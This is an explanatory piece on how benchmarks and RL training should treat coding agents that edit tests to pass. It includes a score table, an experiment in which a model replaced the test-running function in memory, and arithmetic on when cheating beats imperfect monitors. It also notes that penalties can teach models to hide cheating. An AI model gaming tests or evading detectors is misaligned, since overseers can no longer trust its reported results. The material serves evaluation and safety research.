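When an agent has edited tests, the people running the harness can grade the work again with the original tests, void the episode, send it for review, or penalise the agent. The choice can change a benchmark score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 60 and fails 30 without touching the tests. In the other ten it edits tests and passes, but only four of those solutions also pass the original tests. Regrading those ten gives a score of 64%, while voiding them gives 60 out of 90, or about 67%.

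| Treatment of the ten edited episodes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | 70/100 | 70% |
| Grade again with the original tests | 64/100 | 64% |
| Give every one a zero | 60/100 | 60% |
| Void them | 60/90 | 67% |

Voiding episodes here gives the agent a higher score than grading them again, because it removes tasks that the agent mostly failed. An agent that tampers when it is stuck would benefit from having its hardest tasks left out. Voiding is better reserved for episodes that nobody can grade fairly, such as when the task's own tests contradict each other. Even then, removing the task for every agent would be fairer.

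Grading again is a sensible default because it takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent intended. A person should still review differences between the two grades before treating them as cheating.

A zero penalizes the act itself, so it should be given only if the agent broke a clear rule. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives a zero if a model cheated intentionally and the cheat was in the work that the harness graded. This changed the scores of eight of 2,912 trials, because the other affected trials had already scored zero, and it did not change any model's rank. The benchmark publishes the original scores of those trials with its audit data, so readers can apply a different rule. It also mentions that PostTrainBench instead replaces the result of a flagged run with the base model's score.

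### Penalties and screening in training

In training, the response to a flagged test edit affects both the model's score and what it learns. Restoring the tests removes the direct reward for tampering, but an agent that edits a test and also solves the task still gets a full score. Training may then reinforce the edit along with the solution.

A training experiment from December 2025 provides some evidence of this. It compared *penalties*, which lower the reward when cheating is detected, with *screening*, which leaves the detected response out of training. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to programming problems, and a flaw in the environment let its code replace the function that ran the tests. The replacement happened in memory, so none of the file checks described here would have detected it.

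Without any countermeasure, the trained models cheated on about 79% of the test problems. With perfect detection, penalties kept the rate at about zero. Screening removed every successful cheat, but the rate was still 0.9% and rose slowly during training. This is probably because screening removed only responses that passed by cheating. Responses that solved the problem and also tried to replace the function stayed in training, and such attempts became more common. The same could happen with a harness that restores tests but ignores attempts to change them.

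When detection was less accurate, penalties also fell on honest solutions and reduced what the model learned about programming. Screening harmed performance slightly less, by about two percentage points at the same accuracy. Each setting had only three runs, and in most of them the model either avoided cheating almost entirely or learned it thoroughly, so small differences between averages don't mean much.

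Whether a penalty works depends on how often the detector catches the behaviour. In this environment, a response that passed earned 3.5 points and a penalised cheat kept 0.5. If the detector catches a share r of the cheats, the average reward for cheating is

0.5r + 3.5(1 − r) = 3.5 − 3r

At r = 0.9, cheating would earn 0.8 points. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up, reports an average reward of about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honest attempts would earn more overall. By the same formula, cheating would earn more once r fell below 0.75. The digest check in Gomez's experiment caught 41% of the known reward hacks at baseline. With that recall and these rewards, cheating would earn about 2.27 points.

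An average can also hide cases where cheating earns more than honesty. On a problem that the model can't solve, an honest failure earns only 0.5, while cheating earns 0.8 on average. This may be how one of the three runs with a 90% accurate detector learned to cheat in the earlier experiment. A larger penalty of 4 points would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also penalize honest solutions more when the detector wrongly flagged them.

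Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each setting ten times and found that simple penalties often failed, in part because penalising detected behaviour can teach a model to hide it. For test files, this is a reason to first remove the benefit of tampering, by using clean copies or restored tests, and to use at least some of the checks only to measure what the agent does, without affecting its reward.
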